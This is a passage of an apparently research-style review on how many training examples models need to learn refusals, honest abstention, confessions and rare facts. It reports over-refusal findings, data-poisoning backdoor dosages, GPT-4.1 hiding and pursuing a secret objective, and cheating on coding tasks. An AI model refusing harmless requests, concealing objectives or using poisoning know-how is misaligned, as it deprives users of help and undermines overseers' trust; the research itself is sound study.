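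Dilution may matter more for refusals than it did for backdoors, because general instruction data mostly shows an assistant doing what the user asks. In the DataRx experiments, fine-tuning on the ordinary tasks alone, with no harmful examples, made the models more likely to comply with harmful requests, especially at a higher learning rate. In the toy model's terms, f is probably larger for refusals than for a response to a nonsense phrase.

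The missing experiment would be inexpensive. Researchers could add the same 300 refusals to sets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 general examples, train a model on each combined set for one epoch, and then repeat this with fewer refusals.

### Why a pretrained model may need few examples

Pretraining text is full of descriptions of crimes, warnings about danger and people declining to do things. A pretrained model may therefore already represent harm and refusal, in which case fine-tuning only has to make refusal the more likely response to a harmful request. Zhou and colleagues proposed a broad version of this idea, the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style or format to use when responding to users.

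An and colleagues found some of the best evidence for this by training models on responses without the requests. The responses included refusals that explained what was wrong with the request. After training on 1,000 Alpaca responses and 500 refusals, Gemma 2 9B refused 88 percent of harmful requests, compared with 92 percent after training on complete pairs. It must have relied on what it had learned in pretraining to connect the refusals to the right requests, although the explanations would have helped.

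Kim and Kim got similar results without any fine-tuning. They gave base models a prompt containing five sample exchanges, three of which were refusals. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B then complied with no more than 6 percent of direct harmful requests. The prompt also told the models to avoid harmful content, so the result can't be attributed to the sample refusals alone. Still, the models' weights did not change, so the models must have used abilities they already had.

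Training on responses alone worked much less well for some models. With the same 1,000 Alpaca responses and 500 refusals, Gemma 2 2B refused 45 percent of harmful requests, compared with 90 percent after training on instruction-response pairs. Mistral 7B refused 49 percent, compared with 89 percent. Gemma 2 2B may have learned less about harm in pretraining because it is smaller, but size is a less likely explanation for Mistral's result, since Mistral is not much smaller than the Gemma model that did well.

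Bianchi and colleagues also found that models trained to refuse harmful questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained to refuse such instructions. If the examples had only activated a general concept of harm, the grammar of the request should have made little difference.

The broader claim about style is weaker still. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compared training on LIMA's 1,000 examples with training on 1,000 examples of a specific task, either math problems or multi-step questions. The task-specific examples led to much better results on those tasks, which suggests that later training can teach more than a style of answering, at least for reasoning tasks. This result is less of a problem for the narrower claim about refusal, because declining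 a request takes less skill than solving a math problem.

Elicitation plausibly explains why refusal takes few examples, at least in the more capable models, but that doesn't mean the number stays constant as the dataset grows. In the toy model, a behavior that is easy to elicit has a low threshold T or a large gain b from each example. Either one reduces the number of examples needed by the same factor under both hypotheses, but how fast that number grows with the dataset still depends on f.

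### Over-refusal as the cost of more examples

Developers who are unsure how many refusals are enough can increase over-refusal if they add several times the estimate to be safe. The LLaMA model that Bianchi and colleagues trained with 2,000 safety examples gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 safe test prompts that merely sounded dangerous, such as how to kill weeds.

In experiments by An and colleagues, increasing the number of refusals among Alpaca examples from 100 to 500 made Llama refuse 9 percentage points more of the harmful requests, but also 12 points more of the harmless ones. With Dolly and LIMA in place of Alpaca, the refusal rate on harmless requests hardly changed. This suggests that the increase in refusals of harmless requests also depends on the other training data.

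Kim and Kim saw a steeper increase when the safety examples contained only a short refusal with no explanation. As the number of these examples rose from 256 to 2,048, the share of harmless requests that Llama 3.1 8B failed to answer properly rose from 52 to 84 percent on one test set. The additional 1,792 refusals brought almost no benefit on tests of harmful requests, because the model already complied with 3 percent or less of them after training on 256 examples. Kim and Kim counted an answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, a strict standard that makes their refusal rates not comparable with those of An and colleagues.

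Ordinary tests can miss a model's tendency to refuse safe requests. When Ma and colleagues trained a Llama vision model on plain refusals, it still responded appropriately to 98 percent of everyday requests about images. But it had learned to refuse almost anything unfamiliar, and on the harder test with paired images it accepted only 0.25 percent of the safe requests. Adding a brief reason to each refusal in the training data raised that rate to 67 percent, or 74 percent if the reason drew on the image and the request. However, the models that gave reasons also failed to refuse many more of the unsafe requests.

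Kim and Kim kept the number of safety examples at 256 and found that their wording made a large difference. When the training responses opened with a refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist" and then explained it, Llama 3.1 8B properly answered only 39 percent of the harmless requests that sounded harmful. This rose to 60 percent when the refusal came at the end of the response, and to 71 percent when the response contained only the explanation. It reached 80 percent with explanations that named the specific action and its risk. Compliance with harmful requests also rose, but only from 2 percent to 4 or 5 percent.

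The researchers think a standard opening encourages the model to react to alarming words rather than to the meaning of the request. In one test, they put an explicit refusal only in the roughly 51 training responses to requests containing a particular word. When the word was "steal," compliance with harmless requests containing it fell from 64 to 52 percent, while compliance with harmless requests about drugs, killing and shooting did not fall, so the word had begun to work a little like a backdoor trigger. A fixed polite opening, "Thank you for asking!", produced nearly as much over-refusal as the standard refusal did.

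Developers can also train on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, as Meta did for Llama 3. These examples discourage the model from refusing requests it should answer. The ratio of refusals to helpful answers on similar requests may matter more than the refusals' share of the whole dataset, but none of the studies here varied that ratio separately from the number of refusals.

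Meta's released Llama 3.1 8B, which went through full post-training, properly answered 85 percent of the harmless requests in Kim and Kim's test and complied with 4 to 7 percent of the harmful ones. The base model came close to these results after training on 256 well-worded safety examples and 1,024 general ones. For this behavior, changing the content of the examples helped more than adding thousands of them.

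## Honesty and general good conduct in fine-tuning

A request for a bomb recipe is harmful whichever model receives it, so a developer can write one set of refusals and train many models on it. Examples of honesty are harder to reuse. "I don't know" is an honest reply from a model that can't answer a question, but the same example would teach a model that can answer the question to claim that it can't.

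Researchers usually define what a model knows by testing it. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), a question is known if the model answered it correctly before fine-tuning, and unknown if it did not. The training aims to make the model keep answering known questions and abstain from unknown ones. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) notes that this kind of training can produce a model that abstains too often or one that still makes things up.

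Suppose 3,000 examples of "I don't know" work well for one model, and the developer trains the next on ten times as much text. The new model will be able to answer some of those questions, so those examples will be wrong for it. The developer would have to rebuild the set even if the new model needed the same number of examples.

No one can answer certain questions, such as exactly when AI will take over the world. Examples of declining those questions can be reused, which makes them more like examples of refusals.

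### Admitting ignorance

*R-Tuning* and *Alignment for Honesty*, both from 2024, are early examples of this approach. R-Tuning sorted training questions by whether the model seemed able to answer them, and added an expression of uncertainty to the responses for the rest.

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) refined the method on Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers sampled five answers from Llama to each training question and had another language model check them. If all five were wrong, they trained Llama to give the correct answer followed by a special token meaning "I don't know." They also gave these questions a sixth of the weight of questions Llama always got right.

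The HaluEval dataset had 8,000 training questions. The model failed all five attempts on about 48 percent of them, which implies roughly 3,800 examples of admitting ignorance and 4,200 ordinary ones. The figure was 67 percent for medical exam questions (MedQA) and 14 percent for science questions (SciQ). These proportions depended on what the model knew and how the researchers graded it, rather than on a mix they chose. When they accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, the HaluEval figure rose to 67 percent, because this test rejects correct answers that are worded differently. Many of the added admissions were therefore false, and the model trained on them cast doubt on 25 percent of its correct answers, compared with 11 percent for the model trained on the better labels.

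The researchers also reran R-Tuning with the same base model and token. The table shows how often each trained model added the token to its right and wrong answers. The percentages for wrong answers are calculated from the paper's published rates.

| Test set | Right answers flagged, R-Tuning | Right answers flagged, newer method | Wrong answers flagged, R-Tuning | Wrong answers flagged, newer method |
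|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 50% | 11% | 90% | 56% |
| MedQA | 75% | 22% | 90% | 51% |
| SciQ | 44% | 4% | 74% | 22% |

The newer method rarely cast doubt on a right answer, but it missed more errors. On SciQ, it gave no warning for nearly four-fifths of the wrong answers. Whether the newer method is an improvement depends on whether false confidence or needless doubt does more harm.

The behavior carried over to two unfamiliar test sets, where the newer model flagged 17 to 20 percent of its right answers and slightly more than half of its wrong ones. Accuracy was slightly lower than after ordinary fine-tuning, falling from 31.0 to 29.8 percent on HaluEval, from 20.4 to 18.5 percent on MedQA and from 62.7 to 62.6 percent on SciQ. With the same weights but without the token, average accuracy was higher than after ordinary fine-tuning, so the loss seems to come from the admissions.

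*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) varied the share of abstention data from 10 to 50 percent while teaching Llama 3.1 8B 150 new facts. The model's abstention rate rose by nearly 53 percent and its accuracy fell by 6.2 percent. The researchers did not vary the size of the dataset separately, so the result could depend on either the number of abstention examples or their share of the data.

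Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, used a much larger set of other data. They replaced 800, 1,600 or 3,200 of the responses in 64,000 general fine-tuning examples with statements such as "I cannot provide a reliable answer." They then tested four models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on *AbstentionBench* (2025), a collection of tests that includes questions a model should decline to answer. The models generally abstained more as the number of rewritten responses rose, but the share rose too because the total stayed at 64,000.

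The choice of which examples to rewrite made a large difference. When Luo and colleagues rewrote 1,600 random responses, the 7-billion-parameter model abstained on 50 percent of unanswerable questions, up from 47 percent. The rate reached 60 to 63 percent when they instead rewrote the examples they estimated had the strongest effect on abstention, for or against. Only deleting the examples that seemed to discourage abstention had no consistent effect, so the training data apparently had to include examples of the wanted behavior as well.

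The improvement was greatest on questions with no known answer and questions that rest on a false premise, the two kinds the researchers had used to choose the examples. It was much smaller on questions that were subjective or lacked context. But in the 7-billion-parameter model, the proportion of abstentions that were appropriate fell from 77 percent to between 68 and 71 percent. The 1-billion-parameter model's score on a test of math word problems also fell, from 39 to 36 percent, but it fell about as much after random rewriting.

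A model can abstain more often without getting better at judging what it knows. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) found that adding an "Unknown" option to a question made models abstain much more, and attributed this to the extra option itself rather than to its meaning. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) asks for the answer in one prompt and whether the model knows it in another, which lets researchers compare the two responses.

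### Admitting errors and hidden objectives

A model can also be dishonest about things it does know, including its own conduct. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 to admit mistakes. They used 385 high-school-level questions and paired each with a correct answer in one example and a false answer in another. In both, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. These 770 examples were the only fine-tuning data, and three passes over them gave 2,310 exposures.

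The researchers trained the model on the false answers too, so it learned to make mistakes and then admit them. On new questions of this kind, it answered falsely 39 percent of the time but was 96 percent accurate in reporting whether its answers were true. Its scores on three difficult tests of science, math and expert knowledge did not change significantly, though it sometimes needed a prompt to reason step by step.

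They then gave the model four long tasks with a secret objective, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost more, and told it to keep the objective confidential. When asked directly, the original GPT-4.1 always denied having one. The trained model nearly always confessed, and it almost never confessed when it had no secret objective. Under further questioning, it revealed between 28 and 100 percent of the details, depending on the task.

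The training transferred impressively from short factual questions, but honesty may not explain the whole effect. In a separate test, the training reduced how often the model followed its standing instructions over a user's conflicting request, from 72 to 61 percent. Some confessions may therefore come from weaker obedience to the order to keep quiet. Although the model learned to disclose its misconduct, it still pursued its secret objectives as successfully as before.

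The right training example again depended on the model, because a factually accurate example can still teach a model to contradict what it believes. Li and colleagues selected hard questions to which GPT-4.1 consistently gave the same wrong answer, which it presumably believed. Training the model to correctly call that answer false largely eliminated the transfer to secret objectives. Training it to call the answer true restored much of it.

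In another experiment, Li and colleagues mixed the 770 examples with an equal number of tokens of general instruction data. This cut the examples' share of the data from 100 to 50 percent, but the model confessed about as reliably as before and revealed more details. Among these honesty studies, only this experiment added other data while holding the number of examples constant, so the others cannot separate the effect of number from that of share. It is still weak evidence that good behavior depends on a fixed number of examples, because 770 may have been far more than the model needed.

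Contrary examples had a much larger effect than unrelated ones. When the researchers reversed the admission in a random 10 percent of the examples, or 77 of them, the model became less forthcoming about its secret objectives. Doubling the dataset with unrelated instructions had not had this effect. The backdoor experiments on Pythia showed a similar contrast.

### OpenAI's study of beneficial behavior

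Developers can't write training examples for every situation that calls for honesty or other good conduct. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether training on a limited set of situations would improve conduct more widely. They used a language model to write realistic conversations covering 15 traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction, in 12 domains such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation came with criteria for scoring the response.

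These conversations made up 5 percent of the data in a 200-step reinforcement learning run. A baseline model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone. On new conversations testing seven of the traits, the model trained with the added conversations scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.41 for the baseline. It also did better on 44 of 53 other evaluations, which covered areas such as deception, cheating on coding tasks and health advice. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points, and only three evaluations showed a significant decline.

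In a second run, all the beneficial-behavior data concerned health. The model outperformed the baseline on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, on coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for not cheating rose from 14 to 40 percent. A third run left out health and science, and the model still improved on health evaluations. The training evidently changed more than the model's knowledge of one domain.

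The researchers found no loss of ability on tests of science, math, coding and instruction following. But the model became more cautious, and its refusal rate in everyday conversations rose from 1.5 to 2.7 percent. Refusals don't explain most of the improvement. In cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, seven of which tested the trained traits.

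The good conduct was also harder to undo. A prompt telling the models to give bad medical advice lowered the baseline's average score on five health evaluations from 0.40 to 0.14, but the trained model's only from 0.46 to 0.34. After the researchers fine-tuned models on harmful medical advice, scores on a general test of misalignment fell by 0.36 for a model that had not been through reinforcement learning, but by only 0.08 for the model trained on beneficial behavior. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that this second comparison can't show that the beneficial data made the difference, because ordinary reinforcement learning might also have made the model harder to change.

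### Counting examples in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model typically produces several responses to each prompt, so there is no set of prewritten responses to count. The same prompt can also come up again later, and the model will respond differently.

Suppose each of the 200 steps used 1,000 prompts, with 16 responses to each. At 5 percent, 50 prompts per step would be about beneficial behavior. Over the whole run, the model would see such prompts 10,000 times and produce 160,000 scored responses to them. Those could be 10,000 different prompts, or 500 prompts used 20 times each. If the number of updates is what matters, as Souly and colleagues suspected for backdoors, the relevant figure would be only 200. OpenAI did not publish the number of prompts or responses per prompt, so the real totals could be very different.

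The model also learns more from some responses than from others. In many methods, the update depends on how each response scores relative to the others for the same prompt, so if all 16 receive the same score, the model learns nothing from that prompt at that step. A prompt can therefore stop being useful once the model has mastered it, and one that is too hard may contribute nothing until later. A written demonstration, by contrast, shows the model a good response even if the model would never have produced one.

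The effect of fine-tuning depends on the scoring rule as well as the prompts. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained another model on the same conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness and instruction following. It showed no significant improvement on any of ten evaluations, while the original reward produced significant gains on seven. The number and share of conversations were the same in both runs, so the number of prompts alone is a poor measure of how much good conduct a model has been taught.

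The beneficial-behavior data made up 5 percent of every such run, so the study can't show whether number or share matters. Researchers could test this by keeping the prompts and the number of responses to each the same, while adding enough standard training to reduce the beneficial data's share to 0.5 percent. The result would depend on what they added, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to exploit flaws in how its tasks are scored, and more training of that kind could weaken honesty much more than ordinary web text would.

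## How often a rare fact must appear to be remembered

Researchers can count a model's exposures to a fact more easily than its exposures to honesty. They can insert a made-up biography into the training data a known number of times, then check whether the model has learned it. In one large project, they inserted the same texts into a smaller and a larger corpus, and the model trained on the larger one remembered them less well. Backdoors, by contrast, worked about equally well at every dataset size, and this difference needs explaining.

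### Reciting a text and using a fact

A model can remember the wording of a document (verbatim memorization) or the facts in it (factual memorization). *FictionalQA* (Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan et al., 2025) measured both. It tested verbatim memorization by giving the model most of a training document and checking whether the model produced the last 50 tokens exactly. It tested factual memorization with multiple-choice questions about events that the model's training data described only in documents.

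Researchers fine-tuned Llama and Gemma models on data in which about 5 percent of each batch was material about fictional events. Some models trained on news stories, blog posts and other documents in several styles. Others trained on terse fact sheets that listed the people, places and details of each event. The models memorized the fact sheets almost immediately, but these improved their answers the least.

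There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so training repeated each sheet more often. The experiment therefore can't show whether the repetition or the uniform format did the harm. Scores also rose on questions about events that the researchers had left out of training, so some of the improvement must have come from familiarity with this kind of fiction.

### How many exposures it takes

Some early evidence came from OpenAI's 2019 GPT-2 models. One document in their training data listed many Reddit links, some of them hundreds of times. In 2020, researchers had each model write 10,000 continuations of the start of such a link, and counted the link as memorized if it appeared in any of them. The largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, produced every tested link that appeared at least 33 times in the document, but none that appeared 8 or 17 times. The smallest, with 117 million parameters,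 did not produce even a link that appeared 359 times.

In *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens. The data included book excerpts, each 8,192 tokens long, that appeared between 1 and 128 times. The researchers gave each model the opening of an excerpt and compared the next 500 tokens it produced with the original. Substantial recall began at about 64 exposures for the smallest model, 32 for the middle one and 16 for the largest.

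These thresholds mark a gradual rise. The researchers scored overlap from 0 to 1, where unrelated texts score about 0.18. The largest model scored 0.19 after 8 exposures, 0.89 after 64, and 0.97 after 128. The smallest model scored 0.52 after 64 exposures and 0.74 after 128. The corpus was the same size throughout, so the number of exposures and their share of the data rose together.

Larger models also memorized more in fine-tuning. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) tested five Qwen models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters and found that the memorization rate grew as a power of the number of parameters, with an exponent below 1.

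*Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied facts that occur naturally in web text. It tested OLMo-7B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute for AI, on 1,197 facts in 12 languages, and counted the documents that mentioned both halves of each fact, such as France and Paris. The probability of a correct answer rose with the logarithm of that count, with a correlation of 0.93.

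A cutoff of 108 documents best predicted which English facts the model would know, and it was right 82 percent of the time. But the model answered roughly 80 percent of the English questions correctly, so predicting success every time would have been almost as accurate. The cutoffs for other languages ranged from 12 documents in Spanish to 3,485 in Arabic. Common facts also tend to appear in more varied wording and alongside more related information, so frequency may not be the only reason the model knows them.

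The same training run provides weak evidence that share matters. English accuracy reached about 80 percent after 209 billion tokens and hardly improved by 1.7 trillion. If the data was evenly mixed, each fact's count grew about eightfold between those points while its share of the data stayed the same. Under the fixed-count hypothesis, rarer facts should have kept crossing the threshold. But nearly all the English facts the model knew were above the 108-document cutoff, so the test may have contained too few rare facts to show this.

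### Rare sequences that needed fewer presentations

A larger dataset can also make each exposure more effective. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) trained small models on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each. The sequence at rank k appeared with a probability proportional to 1/k, so the tenth appeared a tenth as often as the first. They counted a sequence as memorized once the model predicted its bits with 90 percent accuracy.

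The number of presentations needed, n, fell as sequences got rarer:

n(k) ∝ k^(−α)

The exponent α was about 0.7 for models with 12 layers and 0.85 for models with one. A sequence ten times rarer therefore needed only about a fifth as many presentations in the 12-layer models, and a seventh as many in the one-layer models. Because those presentations came ten times farther apart, memorizing the sequence still took about twice as long in the 12-layer models and 1.4 times as long in the one-layer models.

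Rare sequences probably needed fewer presentations because the models reached the threshold for them later in training, after more practice at memorizing, and not because they were rare. To test this, the researchers replaced all the sequences with new ones partway through training. Accuracy fell to chance, then recovered much faster than it had risen the first time. Sequences of the same rank now needed fewer presentations than before, and the largest one-layer model learned some of them from a single presentation. The researchers call this effect meta-memorization.

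They traced it to what each part of the one-layer models had learned. The attention layer, which passes information between positions in a sequence, learned a general way to identify sequences, while the feedforward layer stored specific sequences. By the end of training on the second set, the models had forgotten the first. When the researchers put back the old feedforward layer but kept the newer attention layer, recall of the first set rose above chance again.

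*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a different kind of network. As the number of images n grew, the number of times each image was shown fell toward a limit a, following a + b/n. Each image's share of the data also shrank, so memorization didn't require a fixed share.

These results suggest that γ in N*(D) can be negative. But all the other data in these experiments was also items to memorize, so it was good practice for memorizing. Web text may provide less practice, and random bits have no meaning that a model could paraphrase. The backdoor experiments on copies of Pythia from three points in pretraining found no such speedup. The trend toward fewer presentations also stopped at a certain rank, which was higher for larger models.

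### The same texts in a larger corpus

The best evidence on dilution comes from *Hubble*, in which Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models of 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens of web text. They inserted book passages, biographies, chat logs and test questions, and chose the number of copies of each at random. They first removed matching documents from the web text, so the counts should be close to exact.

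| | Smaller corpus | Larger corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens | 100 billion | 500 billion |
| Copies of each text | 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 | The same |
| Inserted texts' share of all tokens | 0.08% | 0.016% |
| Average insertions per batch | 17 | 3.4 |
| Updates to the model | 48,000 | 238,500 |

The design crosses the number of copies with corpus size and holds model size constant. On nearly every test, the 8-billion-parameter model's memorization rose more slowly with the number of copies when it trained on the larger corpus. The tests included predicting passages, choosing between two versions of a sentence and filling in missing details of a biography, so the effect was not limited to verbatim recall.

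Wei and colleagues conclude that memorization depends on how frequent a text is relative to the size of the corpus. Their result counts against a strictly fixed number of copies, but it is less clear that the number needed grows in full proportion to the corpus. Under the fixed-share hypothesis, a text in the larger corpus would need 80 copies to match 16 in the smaller one, or 320 to match 64. But the same number of copies would also produce weaker memorization in the larger corpus if γ were 0.3 or 0.5. With two corpus sizes and one run for each combination, any estimate of γ would be rough.

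Dilution also matters less when there are many copies. The researchers tested how well a model's predictions distinguished inserted texts from similar texts it had not trained on. On this measure, 50 percent is chance and 100 percent is perfect. For passages from less popular books in the larger corpus, the 1-billion-parameter model scored 73 percent at 64 copies, and the 8-billion-parameter model reached the same score at 16. That fourfold difference in copies matches the one Xu and colleagues found between models of those sizes. At 256 copies, both models scored essentially 100 percent.

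### Forgetting between exposures

Wei and colleagues also trained six 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, inserting all the texts within a single half or quarter of each model's training. When the texts came in the first quarter, the final model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it remembered more than a model that had trained on the texts throughout the run. During training, memory of the most repeated texts rose as the copies arrived, peaked after the last one and then declined. The number of copies and their share of the whole corpus were the same in every run, so the result could not be predicted from either without knowing the timing.

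A simple calculation shows how forgetting could make a larger corpus weaken memory even when the copies are evenly spread. It is an illustration and doesn't use measured rates of forgetting. Suppose each exposure adds 1 unit of strength, and the model keeps a fraction r of its accumulated strength until the next exposure. Just after exposure number n, the strength is

1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1) = (1 − r^n) / (1 − r)

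With 64 copies, exposures are about 1.6 billion tokens apart in the smaller Hubble corpus and 7.8 billion apart in the larger one. If the model keeps a fraction r of a memory over the shorter gap, it keeps r⁵ over the longer one. The table gives the memory's final strength for three rates of forgetting.

| Strength lost over the shorter gap | Final strength, 100 billion tokens | Final strength, 500 billion tokens |
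|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 62 | 55 |
| 1% | 47 | 20 |
| 10% | 10 | 2.4 |

When forgetting is slow, the corpus size hardly matters. When it is fast, strength levels off at 1/(1 − r), and more exposures at the same spacing no longer help, because each one only replaces what the model has lost since the last. If recall requires a strength of 5, then at the fastest forgetting rate in the table a fact would need about 30 copies in the smaller corpus and 150 in the larger one, which is the same share of each.

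This is the toy model from the first section, applied one exposure at a time, and as before, it may overstate forgetting over long gaps. Each exposure may also add more to the memory as the language model gets better at memorizing.

Forgetting may depend on the number of updates between exposures as well as the amount of text. When Xu and colleagues made their batches four times larger, the 1-billion-parameter model received a quarter as many updates over the same amount of text. It recalled the frequently repeated passages better, by up to 0.15 on the overlap scale. Larger batches also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the experiment did not isolate the effect on forgetting.

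### Why backdoors gave a different result

The difference in spacing may explain much of the disagreement. Most of the Hubble texts appeared far less often than the 250 backdoor documents, so their copies were farther apart.

| Experiment | Exposures | Training tokens | Average tokens between exposures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, 2-billion-parameter model | 250 | 20 to 80 billion | 80 to 320 million |
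| Backdoor, 13-billion-parameter model | 250 | 260 billion | 1 billion |
| Hubble, most repeated texts | 256 | 100 or 500 billion | 0.4 or 2 billion |
| Hubble, texts with 16 copies | 16 | 100 or 500 billion | 6 or 31 billion |

In the backdoor experiments, the poisoned documents may have appeared often enough that the models forgot little between exposures. If so, a backdoor might also need more documents in a corpus of several trillion tokens, where 250 documents would be tens of billions of tokens apart, but no one has tested this.

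The two kinds of experiment also measured different things. The backdoor counts as successful if the model produces any gibberish, and the models far exceeded the threshold, so a moderate weakening could have gone unnoticed. To recite a passage, a model has to get every token right. With a 99.5 percent chance of getting each token right, it will complete 50 tokens 78 percent of the time. At 98 percent per token, the rate falls to 36 percent. This difference in measurement can't be the whole explanation, because Hubble also found dilution on measures that give credit for partial memory.

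A backdoor trigger, which appears nowhere else in the data, is also a much stronger cue than the opening of an ordinary passage. Recall of a passage can depend on details as minor as its position. Xu and colleagues put 4,000 tokens of unrelated text before the excerpts in training, changing most of that text with each repetition, and then prompted the models from the part that stayed the same. Even after 128 exposures, the models' output overlapped with the original no more than unrelated texts do. Yet the 8-billion-parameter model's perplexity on the correct continuation fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128, so it had learned a good deal about the passage that the recall test did not detect.

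### How far a fact resembles a refusal

The birthplace of an invented person is arbitrary, so a model can't work it out from other biographies. Each such fact needs its own exposures, and 3,000 different biographies provide only one per person. But refusing a request about poison and refusing one about burglary can both strengthen the same general tendency, so 3,000 different refusals may act like thousands of exposures to one behavior. That would make refusal less vulnerable to the long gaps that weakened memory in Hubble.

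The comparison with rare facts is closer for specific parts of a model's intended character, such as the exact terms of a policy or the reason its developer gives for a rule. A model is unlikely to infer these from examples of general good conduct. If they appear in only a few dozen documents in a corpus of trillions of tokens, the model may forget them much as it forgets a rare biography.

Ordinary instruction data also works against refusal, whereas nothing in the web text contradicts the birthplace of a made-up person. Hubble's rates of forgetting might therefore underestimate how quickly a model loses refusal after training on instruction data, even if they overestimate it after training on unrelated text.

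Varying the wording of a fact also affects how well a model remembers it. Wei and colleagues trained another 8-billion-parameter model on paraphrased biographies instead of exact copies. When they gave it the rest of the original biography and asked it to choose the missing detail, it was right 89 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent for the model trained on exact copies. When they gave only the person's name, the model trained on paraphrases did better, at least for biographies with many copies. But models trained on paraphrased exam questions did no better than chance on the original questions.

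New facts can also spread where they don't belong, much as refusals can spread to harmless requests. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, added one short text at a time to models' training data, usually in 20 to 40 consecutive batches. After learning a text that associated joy with the color vermilion, a model also described polluted water and human skin as vermilion. The effect was stronger when the model had given the key word a lower probability before training, and it was small when that probability was above about 1 in 1,000.

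Wei and colleagues advise developers to put sensitive data early in training so that the model will forget it. Their results suggest that material a model should remember is better spread through the whole run or placed near the end. The model remembered the late texts even though the learning rate was falling, but the rate fell only to a tenth of its peak. In the backdoor experiments on Llama, examples at the end had little effect when the learning rate declined steadily, so late placement may work only while updates are still large enough.

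## Knowledge that is learned only above a certain share of the data

The texts inserted in Hubble made up less than a tenth of a percent of the data. When a model has hundreds of thousands of facts to learn alongside web text, the facts' share of the data can determine whether it learns any of them. The clearest evidence for the fixed-share hypothesis comes from *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025), in which a model trained on each fact about 3,000 times remembered almost none of them.

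### Biographies mixed with web text

The researchers generated biographies of invented people, each with a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. Each time a biography appeared in training, its five sentences were in a new order, with wording from a small set of templates. The researchers mixed the biographies into FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web text, and trained Pythia models of 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. To test each model, they gave it the start of a sentence about a person and checked whether it completed the fact exactly. Random guessing would be right 0.44 percent of the time.

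The mixing ratio is the fraction of training tokens that come from biographies. The table shows the accuracy of a 70-million-parameter model trained on 32 billion tokens with 320,000 biographies, averaged over three runs.

| Mixing ratio | 10% | 20% | 25% | 30% | 35% | 40% | 45% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 7.3% | 27.5% | 40.4% | 58.1% |

Raising the biographies' share of the data from 10 to 20 percent doubled the exposures to each biography, from about 100 to 200, but did not improve accuracy. Accuracy rose from almost zero to more than a quarter when the share went from 25 to 35 percent, although this increased exposures by only 40 percent.

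The change was sharper in a 410-million-parameter model trained with 1.28 million biographies, where accuracy was near zero at a ratio of 30 percent and about 80 percent at 40 percent. Model size had a similar effect. At each of four ratios, the smallest models learned almost nothing, and accuracy rose above 60 percent once the model passed a certain size. The 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models also had a threshold ratio, though their training runs were much shorter and used far fewer biographies.

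### Whether more exposures make up for a low share

In the runs above, a higher ratio also meant more exposures. To separate the two, Gu and colleagues kept the ratio at 20 percent and trained for longer. They trained the 70-million-parameter model on 512 billion tokens, 16 times as many as before, so each biography appeared about 3,000 times. They trained the 410-million-parameter model for four times as long as before, with about 200 exposures to each biography. Accuracy stayed near zero for both models.

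They also trained the smaller model at three ratios for different lengths of time, so that it always had the same number of exposures.

| Mixing ratio | Exposures per biography | Tokens of web text | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 400 | 3.2 billion | 87.1% |
| 40% | About 400 | 19.2 billion | 39.7% |
| 20% | About 400 | 51.2 billion | 0.5% |

These three runs are one row of the crossed design from the first section, so if the fixed-count hypothesis were correct, accuracy should have been the same in all of them.

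Forgetting between exposures does not obviously explain this. At a ratio of 20 percent, the same biography came up about every 160 million tokens, while even the most repeated texts in Hubble were at least 400 million tokens apart. But Hubble's models were much larger and may have forgotten more slowly.

The number of updates didn't explain the result either. The pattern was the same across a fourfold range of batch sizes, so it depended on how often a biography appeared per token of training rather than per update.

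Gu and colleagues also measured how much training the smaller model needed to reach 40 percent accuracy. For ratios of 30 percent and above, the required number of steps T closely followed

T = A e^(1.51/r)

where r is the mixing ratio and A is a constant. According to this fit, lowering the ratio from 40 to 30 percent makes the model need 3.5 times as many tokens in total and 2.6 times as many exposures. In the formula N*(D) = kD^γ, that is a γ of about 0.77. At 25 percent, the model needed more than twice as much training as the fit predicted, which puts γ at about 0.9 or higher between 30 and 25 percent. The requirement therefore came closer to a fixed share as the biographies became more diluted.

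### Why a model might leave facts unlearned

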